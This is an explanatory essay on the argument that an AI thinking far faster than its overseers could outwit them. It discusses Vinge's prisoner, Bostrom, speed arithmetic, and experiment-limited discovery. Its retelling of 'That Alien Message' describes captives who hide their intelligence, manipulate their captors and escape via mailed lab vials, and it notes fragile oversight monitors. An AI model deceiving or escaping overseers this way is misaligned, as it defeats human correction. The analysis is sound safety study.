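# The argument that a faster, better-resourced AI could dominate its overseers

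## What does the argument say?

The argument from speed and resources is one of the older arguments for taking AI risk seriously. It holds that an AI that thinks much faster than its *overseers*, and has more computing power to think with, could get the better of them even if they own and control the computer it runs on. Overseers are the people or institutions that run an AI system and can inspect, correct, pause or stop it. The AI does not have to be cleverer than a gifted human at any given moment, because its advantage comes mostly from having much more time to think.

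The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, in which simulated humans outwit the slow beings who run their universe. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the same point in a few sentences in 1993.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own houses, with only a limited data link to their captors. The captors think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Vinge had "little doubt" that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could give "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

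If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its captors, ten years for the prisoner take about five minutes of the captors' time. A captor who spends an hour checking a piece of advice gives the prisoner 114 years to prepare the next piece. The prisoner doesn't have to break a lock, because it chooses what to send over the data link, and the captors will eventually act on some of it, since they keep the prisoner to get something from it.

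Vinge was answering the nanotechnology engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* the essay cites. In Vinge's account, Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened humanity's position, but thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results, and use those results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He used the prisoner example to argue against physical barriers. He objected to rules built into the machine's mind on commercial grounds, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly weaker, and competition would favour the unrestricted model. A similar objection could be made to slowing the prisoner down or ignoring most of its advice, since the captors would lose much of what they wanted the prisoner for, and a rival might not be so careful.

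This thought experiment is thin evidence. Vinge did not say what the advice would be or why the captors would fall for it, and he chose the figure of a million only for illustration. A human locked in a house also already knows how the outside world works and how captors of the same species think, which a machine might not. Systems trained on a large share of human writing start with a good deal of that knowledge, so the analogy is closer than it was in 1993. The thought experiment does establish that "we will check everything before we use it" is an incomplete safety plan until someone says how fast the checking goes.

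### Which kind of superintelligence the argument needs

Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and doubted that it was the most important case. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. Vinge also expected the fast human-like mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and wrote later in the essay that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, a few thousand years would pass in a day or two. So even on Vinge's account, later hours of thought may be worth much less than the first ones.

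The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

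Bostrom's illustrations of speed are vivid, and Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the main passage. A simulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind running at 10,000 times would watch it sink toward the carpet for several hours. (Bostrom is being a little generous here: a cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which comes to about an hour and a quarter.)

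The argument depends mainly on speed superintelligence, and its claim about total resources also relies on collective superintelligence. It does not require quality superintelligence, which is a large part of its appeal. To follow it, people only have to imagine competent humans with far more time, not describe a kind of thought that no human has ever had.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though. *Superintelligence 5* points out that adding minds helps only where the task can be divided, that the minds lose time communicating, and that no single member of the group becomes as fast as a speed superintelligence. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually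 lead to the others. A fast mind might, for instance, use its extra time to design a better one. That would strengthen the conclusion, but the argument from speed and resources is meant to work without it.

The argument requires the system to be roughly as good as a capable human at the skills that matter for outwitting humans, such as planning and persuasion, because speed only multiplies what a mind can already do. Vinge's example is a dog's mind, which might never reach human insight however fast it ran. Similarly, a system that is superb at mathematics but poor at judging people would do far more mathematics at high speed, but perhaps not gain much else.

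### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are language models, and describing their speed requires two terms. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. *Inference* means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training happens beforehand and may take months.

*Serial speed* is how fast one instance of a system completes steps that must follow one another. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs five minutes to work through a proof that takes 30,000 tokens, if each line depends on the one before. More machines running the model at the same rate would not shorten that time. *Parallel copies* are instances of the same model running at the same time on different work. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one.

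The *speed-up factor* is how many times faster a system does a given piece of thinking than a person does. If an analyst needs five hours to write a memo and the system writes an equally good one in three minutes, the factor for that memo is 100. It may be very different for another task. *Subjective time* is the amount of thinking a mind gets done, expressed as the time a person would need for it. The term applies whether or not the machine experiences anything. At 100 times human speed, a system gets 800 hours of thinking done in an eight-hour night, which would take an office worker twenty forty-hour weeks.

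How much a given speed-up factor gives a system depends on how long its overseers look away:

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time during a one-hour review | Subjective time during an eight-hour night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 4.2 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | about 14 months | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 913 years |

The bottom rows describe a very different situation from the top ones. An overseer facing a factor of 10 is like a manager returning from a long weekend. In Vinge's example, a century passes for the captive while its captors are at lunch.

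Running more copies also increases the total amount of thinking, but it does not lengthen any single line of reasoning. A thousand copies at 100 times human speed would each do about 33 days of thinking in one night, or about 91 years in total. Forecasts often conflate these two quantities. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, in the essay series Situational Awareness, treats them separately. It predicts that once AI matches human researchers, developers could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards run them at ten or more times human speed. The 100 million would be a workforce larger than that of most countries, working at an ordinary pace. Only the increase in speed would change how long overseers have to react to any one of those workers.

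### The five premises

With these terms the argument can be laid out in full.

1. The system gets far more subjective time than its overseers.
2. The system has more thinking resources in total than its overseers have.
3. Thought can replace most observation and experiment.
4. Slow overseers cannot notice what the system is doing and respond in time.
5. These advantages are enough for dominance.

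It follows that the system could dominate its overseers, even if they hold the hardware. No author states the premises in quite this way, and different versions depend on different ones. Vinge's example of the prisoner depends almost entirely on subjective time and the slowness of the captors. Total resources matter little in it because the prisoner is alone in the house.

The claims about time and resources are about machines, and engineers can measure much of the relevant evidence. More speed can partly make up for fewer resources, and vice versa, since a hundred million copies of a modestly sped-up system may be as hard to supervise as a single very fast mind. But "resources in total" has to include everything the overseers have, including their computers and any other AI systems that work for them.

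The argument includes the claim about thought and experiment because an AI would have to dominate its overseers in the physical world, which does not speed up when a mind does. If a plan needs a chemical reaction that takes a week, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed waits 192 subjective years for the result. Unless thinking can replace most such waiting, the AI's extra time is largely wasted.

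The premise about slow overseers now also arises in the automation of AI research. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that AI systems doing such research produce information too fast and in too great a volume for humans to oversee, and that proposed remedies, such as automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, are fragile. Volume matters as much as speed, because a reviewer who could follow one researcher working at ten times the normal pace might still be unable to follow ten thousand working at the normal pace.

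Overseers are also usually organisations, which tend to be slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter who takes chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but the company as a whole doesn't deliberate about the theft. It decided how to handle shoplifting months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures. Overseers who must deliberate during an emergency are far too slow to counter a fast system, but a response they have prepared in advance can be as quick as the mechanism that carries it out.

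Even if all five premises are true, they show only that a system could dominate its overseers, not that it would want to. Readers of Vinge's story assume the motive without noticing, because anyone locked in a house would like to get out. A machine may have no such wish, and a very fast system that wanted its overseers to stay in charge would use its extra centuries to help them. Separate arguments, about goals and how training shapes them, address whether advanced systems are likely to want power. The argument from speed and resources matters to those arguments because, if it is right, overseers who get the goals wrong may not have time to correct the mistake.

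### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the online supplement, under the heading *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they write that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. Such minds would never need to sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. These advantages combine Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat improvements in the quality of thinking as a further advantage.

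Yudkowsky and Soares's main figure is a 10,000-fold speed advantage over human thought on existing computer hardware, which they derive by comparing the switching rate of transistors with the firing rate of neurons. They present this as how fast human-style thinking could in principle go. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they cite the same chapter of the book as showing that machine superintelligences would *likely* think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. The second claim is much stronger, because a chip may allow a speed that no working AI design on that chip comes near.

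Yudkowsky and Soares concede more about experiments than Vinge did. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

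They then argue that the hour in the store can shrink too, because a fast thinker will use its surplus time to look for ways around the wait. It can search old observations for the answer, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can run many tests at once and accept results that take enormous effort to untangle, because it can spare the effort. Sometimes it can skip the test by building a device that works whatever the answer turns out to be.

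Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as their historical example. Planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. This shows that people can overcome a bottleneck by working on it, but the project still took thirteen years with many very able people trying to go faster. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that faster minds would have found the better methods much sooner. The example doesn't show whether that is true, because it doesn't separate the time spent thinking up the methods from the time spent building and testing the machines.

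Yudkowsky and Soares use history to support the last step of the argument, from advantage to dominance. They say groups of humans have repeatedly turned fairly small leads in science, technology and strategy into dominance over other groups, and they give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains did not differ significantly from those of the people they conquered. They reason that the larger lead they expect AI to have should be more than enough. However, the conquistadors already had ships, steel and horses when they arrived. An AI whose only lead is in thinking, and which runs on someone else's computer, would first have to turn that lead into a physical one.

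## What does "That Alien Message" show, and how much can be deduced from little data?

Yudkowsky's story is about captives whose only advantage over their captors is their thinking. They cannot physically act in the captors' world, and for most of the story they cannot reply to them. The story explores how far thinking can get them when they receive only a little information at a time.

### The story

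*That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1,005 milliseconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars lie at very different distances, but their changes arrive at regular intervals only on Earth, so something must be aiming them there. People start to read the changes as bits, the ones and zeros of computer data.

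The bits fall into groups of 32. After 16,384 of them, about four and a half hours in, the sequence begins to nearly repeat. People eventually work out that they are receiving a frame row by row, with 512 cells to a row and 32 bits to a cell. After 256 rows, the stars stop changing. The frame holds 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. It takes seven weeks to arrive, and the next frame comes ten years later.

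Before the second frame arrives, scientists narrow the field to two theories. Some think the first frame is a flat view of objects in a five-dimensional space, while others think it is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Because it is easy to invent a theory that fits data already seen, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second frame fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like the output of the leading automata. The third forces a large revision, since it takes three snapshots to see an acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, forty years after the first, looks almost exactly as people expected.

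Over the following millennia, humans work out that the frames show tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that they live in a simulation, and that the creatures running it are not very bright but could switch it off, so they hide how clever they are. Most of the species goes into cold storage while a crew of nine geniuses keeps watch. After a million years the creatures explain how to reply. Without the creatures ever suspecting anything, the humans learn their psychology, talk their way onto their internet and read a few of their physics papers. Then the humans solve the creatures' equivalent of protein folding, send instructions to laboratories, and trick somebody into mixing vials that came in the mail. The vials contain the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines, which let the humans act physically in the outer world.

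All this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up factor of about 60 billion. In a 2024 animated adaptation, which Yudkowsky reviewed, a million years pass in about three hours, a factor of about 3 billion. The factor was one million for Vinge's prisoner, and the main figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is 10,000. At 10,000, the captives would have 82 years in three days of their captors' time.

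The size of the speed advantage matters less than it seems, though, because the humans spend nearly all of the half billion years waiting. They take forty years to first deduce the physics and about a century to work out protein folding. A group thinking at only 10,000 times human speed could do both in under a week, provided that it had everything else Yudkowsky gives his humans.

### What the captives start with

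That "everything else" includes a whole civilisation of captives. If one person in a thousand is an Einstein, a planet with today's population has about eight million of them. If a million researchers spend ten years on each frame, each frame gets ten million person-years of study. A single mind running at 10,000 times human speed would need a thousand years of outside time to match that, even if one mind could do all the work.

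The captives also have a universe of their own, where they can build computers and telescopes without asking and run physical experiments to sharpen their methods. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected to the animation on the ground that a real AI has only the computing power that people give it. The story assumes the captives have these resources, so it cannot show how they compare with what a real AI would have.

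The captors are also naive. They have apparently never done this before, they don't look at what the humans are thinking or building, and they grant internet access after half an hour of conversation. In the same comment, titotal imagined a more realistic opening message, in which creatures who had already had trouble with an earlier civilisation warn the humans that they are watching every move and will delete the universe at the first sign of tampering. Developers meet weaker AI systems before stronger ones, so they should get some of that experience. Yudkowsky's humans also keep a secret for a million years without one defector, which is hard to believe, though perhaps less so for identical copies of a machine.

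The story assumes most of the five premises. It stipulates the extra time, the resources and the inattentive overseers, and the escape follows fairly easily from them. Yudkowsky argues for a narrower claim, that people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner could learn from a little data. This claim bears on the premise that thought can replace most observation and experiment.

The humans in "That Alien Message" depend on experiments more than the story's reputation suggests. They learn a good deal about the outer world's physics from the frames, but after millennia of watching they still don't know all of it. They fill in much of the rest from papers reporting the creatures' experiments, and make better use of those experiments than the creatures did. They then rely on the creatures' laboratories to make the proteins.

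### The ideal reasoner and the falling apple

The strongest claim about data in "That Alien Message" concerns an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam. Yudkowsky writes that by the third frame it would be directly considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps ranked behind Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might do so from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that masses exert on each other. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, masses curve space and time, and falling objects follow the curvature.

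The standard of perfection behind the claim is *Solomonoff induction*, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit of length halves the weight and simple hypotheses count for most. As data come in, the reasoner strikes out every program whose output disagrees with them. If $M(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the data $x$, then the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

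$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

where $x1$ means the data so far followed by a 1.

Suppose the data so far are ten repetitions of 01. One program prints 01 forever. Another prints those twenty digits and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but if the second program is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight, so the reasoner confidently expects the pattern to continue. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process is producing the data, the total error of such predictions stays below a limit set by the length of the shortest program for that process. The reasoner therefore needs little data to learn a law that is short to write down.

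How quickly a reasoner can narrow down the hypotheses depends on how much each bit rules out. Suppose the surviving programs together give probability $p$ to the next bit being a 1. A 1 then removes a share $1-p$ of the remaining weight, and a 0 removes a share $p$. On average the bit removes $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. A reasoner who removes half the weight with each bit can find one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones in about 30 bits, while one who removes only a quarter needs about 72. For a trillion hypotheses the numbers are 40 and 96. The second reasoner always needs about 2.4 times as much data, which is a small handicap when one frame contains four million bits.

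Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can extract from data, but argues that it is far above anything the humans in the story achieve. The arithmetic supports this, but it assumes that every bit carries as much information as a bit can. Most bits in a video carry very little, because the earlier ones already predict them. People learn almost nothing from the story's fifth frame, although it has four million bits. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which contains hardly more information than a Game Boy camera's snapshot of the same scene. The number of frames matters much less than whether they show anything that would look different under a different theory.

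### Searching costs more than seeing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed anything ever will. An approximation on a real machine has to cut the search short. Even then, there are $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, so trying them all takes at least about $2^n$ steps, and each extra bit doubles the work.

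Raw speed therefore helps surprisingly little. A million is roughly $2^{20}$, so a mind that becomes a million times faster can search programs only 20 bits longer (two and a half characters of ordinary text) in the same time.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time in three days | Extra program length within reach of brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82 years | 13 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 8,200 years | 20 bits |
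| 3 billion (the animation) | 25 million years | 31 bits |
| 60 billion (the story) | 500 million years | 36 bits |

Defenders of the apple claim have guessed that a statement of general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, which is tiny compared with a video frame. They may well be right. But even a 100-character program is 800 bits long, and there are $2^{800}$ possible strings of that length, a number with 241 digits. A brute-force search therefore couldn't find the answer, even though it is short enough for the data to identify.

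Good reasoners, however, find part of an answer, check that it works, and build on it, rather than trying every string of symbols in order. Suppose someone can find a 100-bit program in five pieces of 20 bits each and can tell when each piece is right. The search then takes about five million steps. Without such clues, it takes $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. A millionfold speed-up also helps much more when searching in pieces, because it allows each piece, rather than only the whole program, to be 20 bits longer.

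Success then depends on whether a reasoner can recognize a partly correct answer. With good encryption this can be impossible, because even a short program can produce output that looks like pure noise to anyone who hasn't got the program exactly right. In physics, partly correct answers have mostly been recognizable. Newton's laws are not the final theory, but they work very well, and physicists could see that long before anyone had a better theory.

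### A contest to decode a file

In the summer of 2022, users of the forum LessWrong tried a small version of the story's problem. The contest came out of an argument on the forum about whether reasoners with limited computing power could do anything like what the story's humans do. An organiser posted a binary file, explained only by a short fiction in which a friend at NASA emails it to a cryptanalyst. Readers had about two weeks and could work together. To win, they had to describe exactly what process had generated the file, preferably by writing a short program that reproduced it.

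The file was 16,760 bytes long, about a thirtieth of one of the story's frames. Readers plotted the bytes and saw a pattern that repeated every eight bytes, the length of a standard computer format for decimal numbers. Read in that format, the file was a list of 2,095 numbers, all between about −4 and 4.2. The first three were 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Readers noticed that many numbers appeared next to their negatives, and that some were exactly half of an earlier number. For example, the fourth number, 0.65, is half of the first.

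One reader then found the whole rule, two days after the start. The program starts with a queue of three given numbers and generates the rest. If the next two numbers in the queue are both between −2 and 2, it adds three numbers to the end: their product plus one, and their difference taken both ways round. Otherwise it reads only the next number and adds half of it to the end. (The sixth number, 0.675, is −0.5 × 0.65 + 1.) An ordinary zip program could only shrink the file to 59% of its original size, while the reader's program reproduced every bit in under twenty lines.

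This is good evidence against the brute-force picture. No computer could have found those twenty lines by trying every possibility, but a group of hobbyists found them over a couple of evenings because they could confirm each discovery and use it to find the next. It is weaker evidence for the story. The number format was a human standard that the solvers' own computers used, a choice the organiser later regretted, and he called the challenge a little too easy. The file also recorded everything the process did from its first step, whereas a webcam records a small, blurred part of a much larger process, with no guarantee that twenty lines will explain it.

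The follow-up contest, *Challenge*, was meant to be much harder. Its generating program was about as short as the first contest's, but it used only whole numbers and took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The long run time makes guesswork slow, since testing a million candidate programs at ten minutes each would take one laptop about twenty years.

An art project came closer to the story's setting in May 2023, when a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message and three radio observatories on Earth picked it up. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. Decoding it took about a year, until a father and daughter found that it depicted five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. ESA reported that the message's meaning was still an open question even then, although its composers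 were human and had learned the same chemistry as the decoders. Finding a message's structure can be quick and still leave most of the interpretation to do.

Some of the early steps in decoding such a message may become routine. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that finds the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in its bits. The 1,679-bit picture that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974 is a natural test case. The humans in the story had to do the same job when they worked out that their bits formed rows of 512 cells.

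### Many worlds fit the same frames

Three frames of an apple have a great many possible explanations. The contest avoided this problem because its file had one short explanation that was plainly better than all the others.

titotal examined the claim at length in 2023, reading it to mean that the reasoner would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of apple and one of grass. That is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's words strictly require. But a weaker reading risks being empty. Solomonoff induction already has every computable hypothesis on its list before it sees anything, so the apple must do something to move general relativity up the list.

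titotal grants the reasoner a good deal. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might be enough to show that it is a solid object in three dimensions, because the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edges. With a third frame the reasoner can see that the apple is accelerating. After that the frames mostly repeat the news.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to deduce. Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, but on a webcam, two apples falling side by side do not appear to move toward each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, because of an error in the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder.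 When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

To prefer Newton's theory, the reasoner would have to suppose that an object about $10^{25}$ times as massive as the apple is out of shot. Simpler explanations fit just as well: the ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard a spaceship whose engines are running. The reasoner also cannot see that gravity weakens with distance, because it changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

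General relativity would be even harder to deduce, because near the Earth's surface its predictions differ from Newton's by something like one part in a billion. Astronomers had to look beyond the Earth for the difference. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), the theory explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers had known about for decades. It then predicted how far starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, which observers checked during the eclipse of 1919.

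titotal finishes with a trick. Both pictures in the post, the apple and the grass, are computer graphics, and neither program contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Defenders of Yudkowsky made several replies in the discussion that followed, some of them good. Any reasoner that thinks about the world will assume that it extends beyond the edge of the picture, so an unseen planet is not a far-fetched idea. In three dimensions, an influence spreading out from a point naturally follows an inverse-square law. Apples and grass also need chemistry, which needs quite particular laws of physics, and a powerful enough reasoner might work back to those laws. The computer graphics are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because someone in a world with real apples had to make them.

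The defenders also disputed that Newton's theory is simpler. It is easier for people to calculate with, but Solomonoff induction penalises length, not slow calculation. Einstein's equations might look very short to a mind that knew the geometry of curved spaces as well as people know flat ones. Titotal's spaceship example also involves the observation from which Einstein began, that a person in a sealed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

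These replies make it plausible that a very strong reasoner would *think of* general relativity early, but not that three frames would give it much reason to believe the theory. Solomonoff induction scores a hypothesis on predicting all the pixels, so besides the laws of physics, the program has to specify a camera, a planet, an apple, and where they all are. The crude rule "red patches speed up as they move down the picture" needs almost none of that. If the full theory takes just 100 more bits to specify than the crude rule, it starts with odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1 against it, and those odds hold until the crude rule gets something wrong. Real video has plenty of detail that the crude rule would get wrong, such as shadows and reflections, so the odds would shift toward some kind of three-dimensional physics, though very little of that detail is evidence about gravity in particular.

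The story's more ambitious deductions have the same problem. Its humans work out from the frames that the creatures probably evolved asexually and sometimes exchange brain content. In the comment on the animation, titotal found this ridiculous, because a five-dimensional animal could come to be touching a rock in far too many ways. Although physics can be described compactly, the evolutionary history of a species is mostly accident. No short program generates that history, so an observer has to learn it piece by piece.

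The distinction between thinking of a theory and having grounds to believe it matters a great deal to the argument about overseers, because a captive planning an escape has to act on its beliefs about the outside. If ten thousand accounts of its captors fit everything it has seen, more time to think will improve its list of accounts, but a plan that depends on one of them will probably fail.

### Starting from the written record

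Another objection is that Yudkowsky's humans do not start from nothing, though for real systems this point supports the story's argument. By the first frame, the humans have thousands of years of mathematics and science, all developed in a universe that works much like the one outside, though with fewer dimensions. They know what an object is and that simple laws tend to be right. An AI whose whole experience was a webcam would have none of this knowledge.

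Actual AI systems train on human writing, including physics textbooks, records of past experiments and an enormous amount about how people think and what persuades them. They don't need to infer general relativity from a falling apple, because their training data already describes it. In this respect they start far ahead of the story's humans, who had to reconstruct their captors' psychology from the sight of their tentacles. The argument about overseers would therefore lose little even if the apple claim were entirely false.

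The written record doesn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has done. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid proof settles a question without any observation. It does matter in physics, and Science 2.0 gives the example of quantum gravity. Physicists already have several mathematically developed theories that try to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, but they lack the measurements to choose among them. An AI could write a better theory, but testing it would require data that no one has yet collected.

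*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do when the written record cannot help, using 22 simulated worlds with deliberately strange laws of motion. The model places test particles in a world, gets back slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and plans its next experiment. At the end it submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation, and it passes only if both are good. The best of eleven models passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed where the explanation involved something they could not see directly, such as a hidden kind of particle or an extra dimension. Inferring the unseen planet under the apple is the same type of problem. The model with the most accurate predictions was not the one that gave the best explanations.

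Those models knew that they were looking for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell the models to look for one. They put twelve models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and invited them to explore. One law of physics was altered in fourteen of the fifteen scenes. In one scene, a red ball drifted steadily north, and pushing or throwing any object made the force on it stop for a while. To score, a model had to state the altered law correctly and support it with its own experiments.

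GPT-6-Astra did this in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law equally often, but its experiments never properly supported its reports. Some models saw the strange motion but continued with their original plans. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its score rose to 28.6%. When they stopped it from building instruments, its score fell to 4.8%, a fairly direct measure of how much it depended on being able to experiment.

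Newer models will probably do better on both tests, which are harder than working in the ordinary world, where what a model has read is mostly true. Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Astra more time to think by raising its exploration limit from 100 turns to 500, but it made no more discoveries. It stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open. Stopping early looks more like a habit that training could change than a limit on what a longer investigation could find.

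## How fast do AI systems think compared with people?

The speed-up factor is about 60 billion in "That Alien Message" and 10,000 in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. For the fastest version of a leading model on sale in 2026, it is between 3 and a few hundred, depending on the task and how it is counted. Estimates in the millions mostly come from comparing the parts of a computer with those of a brain.

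### Comparing the parts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the speed of brains and computers in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while computers can send them as light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster. For any two parts of a mind to be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, but an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

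Bostrom drew a narrower conclusion from these ratios than people often do. He expected machines to have a large advantage in work that needs long sequences of steps. Neurons are so slow that anything a brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps, so brains rely on doing many things at once. A machine wouldn't necessarily complete a human-sized thought ten million times faster, because its version of the thought might take more steps, and each step might take many clock cycles.

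In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recommends showing sceptics a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who hardly seem to move. The sceptics should then picture AI systems all over the world acting ten million times faster than people for a year, which would be ten million years for the AI. Critch had tried the argument on about thirty people, half of whom saw the film. Those who saw it spent considerably more time thinking up ways that things could go wrong.

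That is evidence that the film is persuasive, but not that the number is right. Several readers doubted that any AI would run ten million times faster than a person, although one thought the argument would mostly still work at 100 times. Another worked out from the camera's frame rate that the film slows time by a factor of about 26. A one-second wave of the hand would last 26 seconds at that factor and nearly four months at ten million.

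Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 rests on the same kind of comparison but is a thousandth of Bostrom's ratio. It allows for a good deal of inefficiency, but less than current systems have.

### One token takes a long chain of steps

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains much of the gap between a processor's clock speed and the speed at which an AI thinks. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the model passes numbers through perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies them by large grids of numbers (matrices) and can't start until the previous layer has finished.

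A single tick of the clock achieves very little of this. On the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. With 100 layers and two such multiplications in each, a token needs

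$$200 \times 100\ \text{microseconds} = 20\ \text{milliseconds}$$

so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second, which is not far above human reading speed.

This is a good argument against inferring speed of thought from a chip's clock speed, but 50 tokens a second was closer to a limit on economical speed than on possible speed. The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication applies to an operator who wants to keep the chip busy. An operator willing to waste most of the chip's capacity could use much smaller multiplications. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which works out to about 1,100 tokens a second.

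In the discussion below the post, an engineer who works on AI chips imagined hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the model. A version for a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's next-generation H100 chips, but might run a million times faster than a brain. Another commenter pointed out that signals would have to cross all that silicon. A larger version, with $10^{15}$ circuits, would cover about two square kilometres, and light needs several microseconds to cross a kilometre. The engineer answered that designers would divide the machine into many chips, each with its own clock, but expected nobody to build it because slower hardware shared by many users would earn far more.

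Another commenter suggested that whenever a computer can do a task at all, it does it far faster than a person. Chess was one exception in 1997, when programs on home computers needed vastly more time than the best human players to match them. A new ability may be slow and expensive at first and become fast later.

### What limits the speed of one instance

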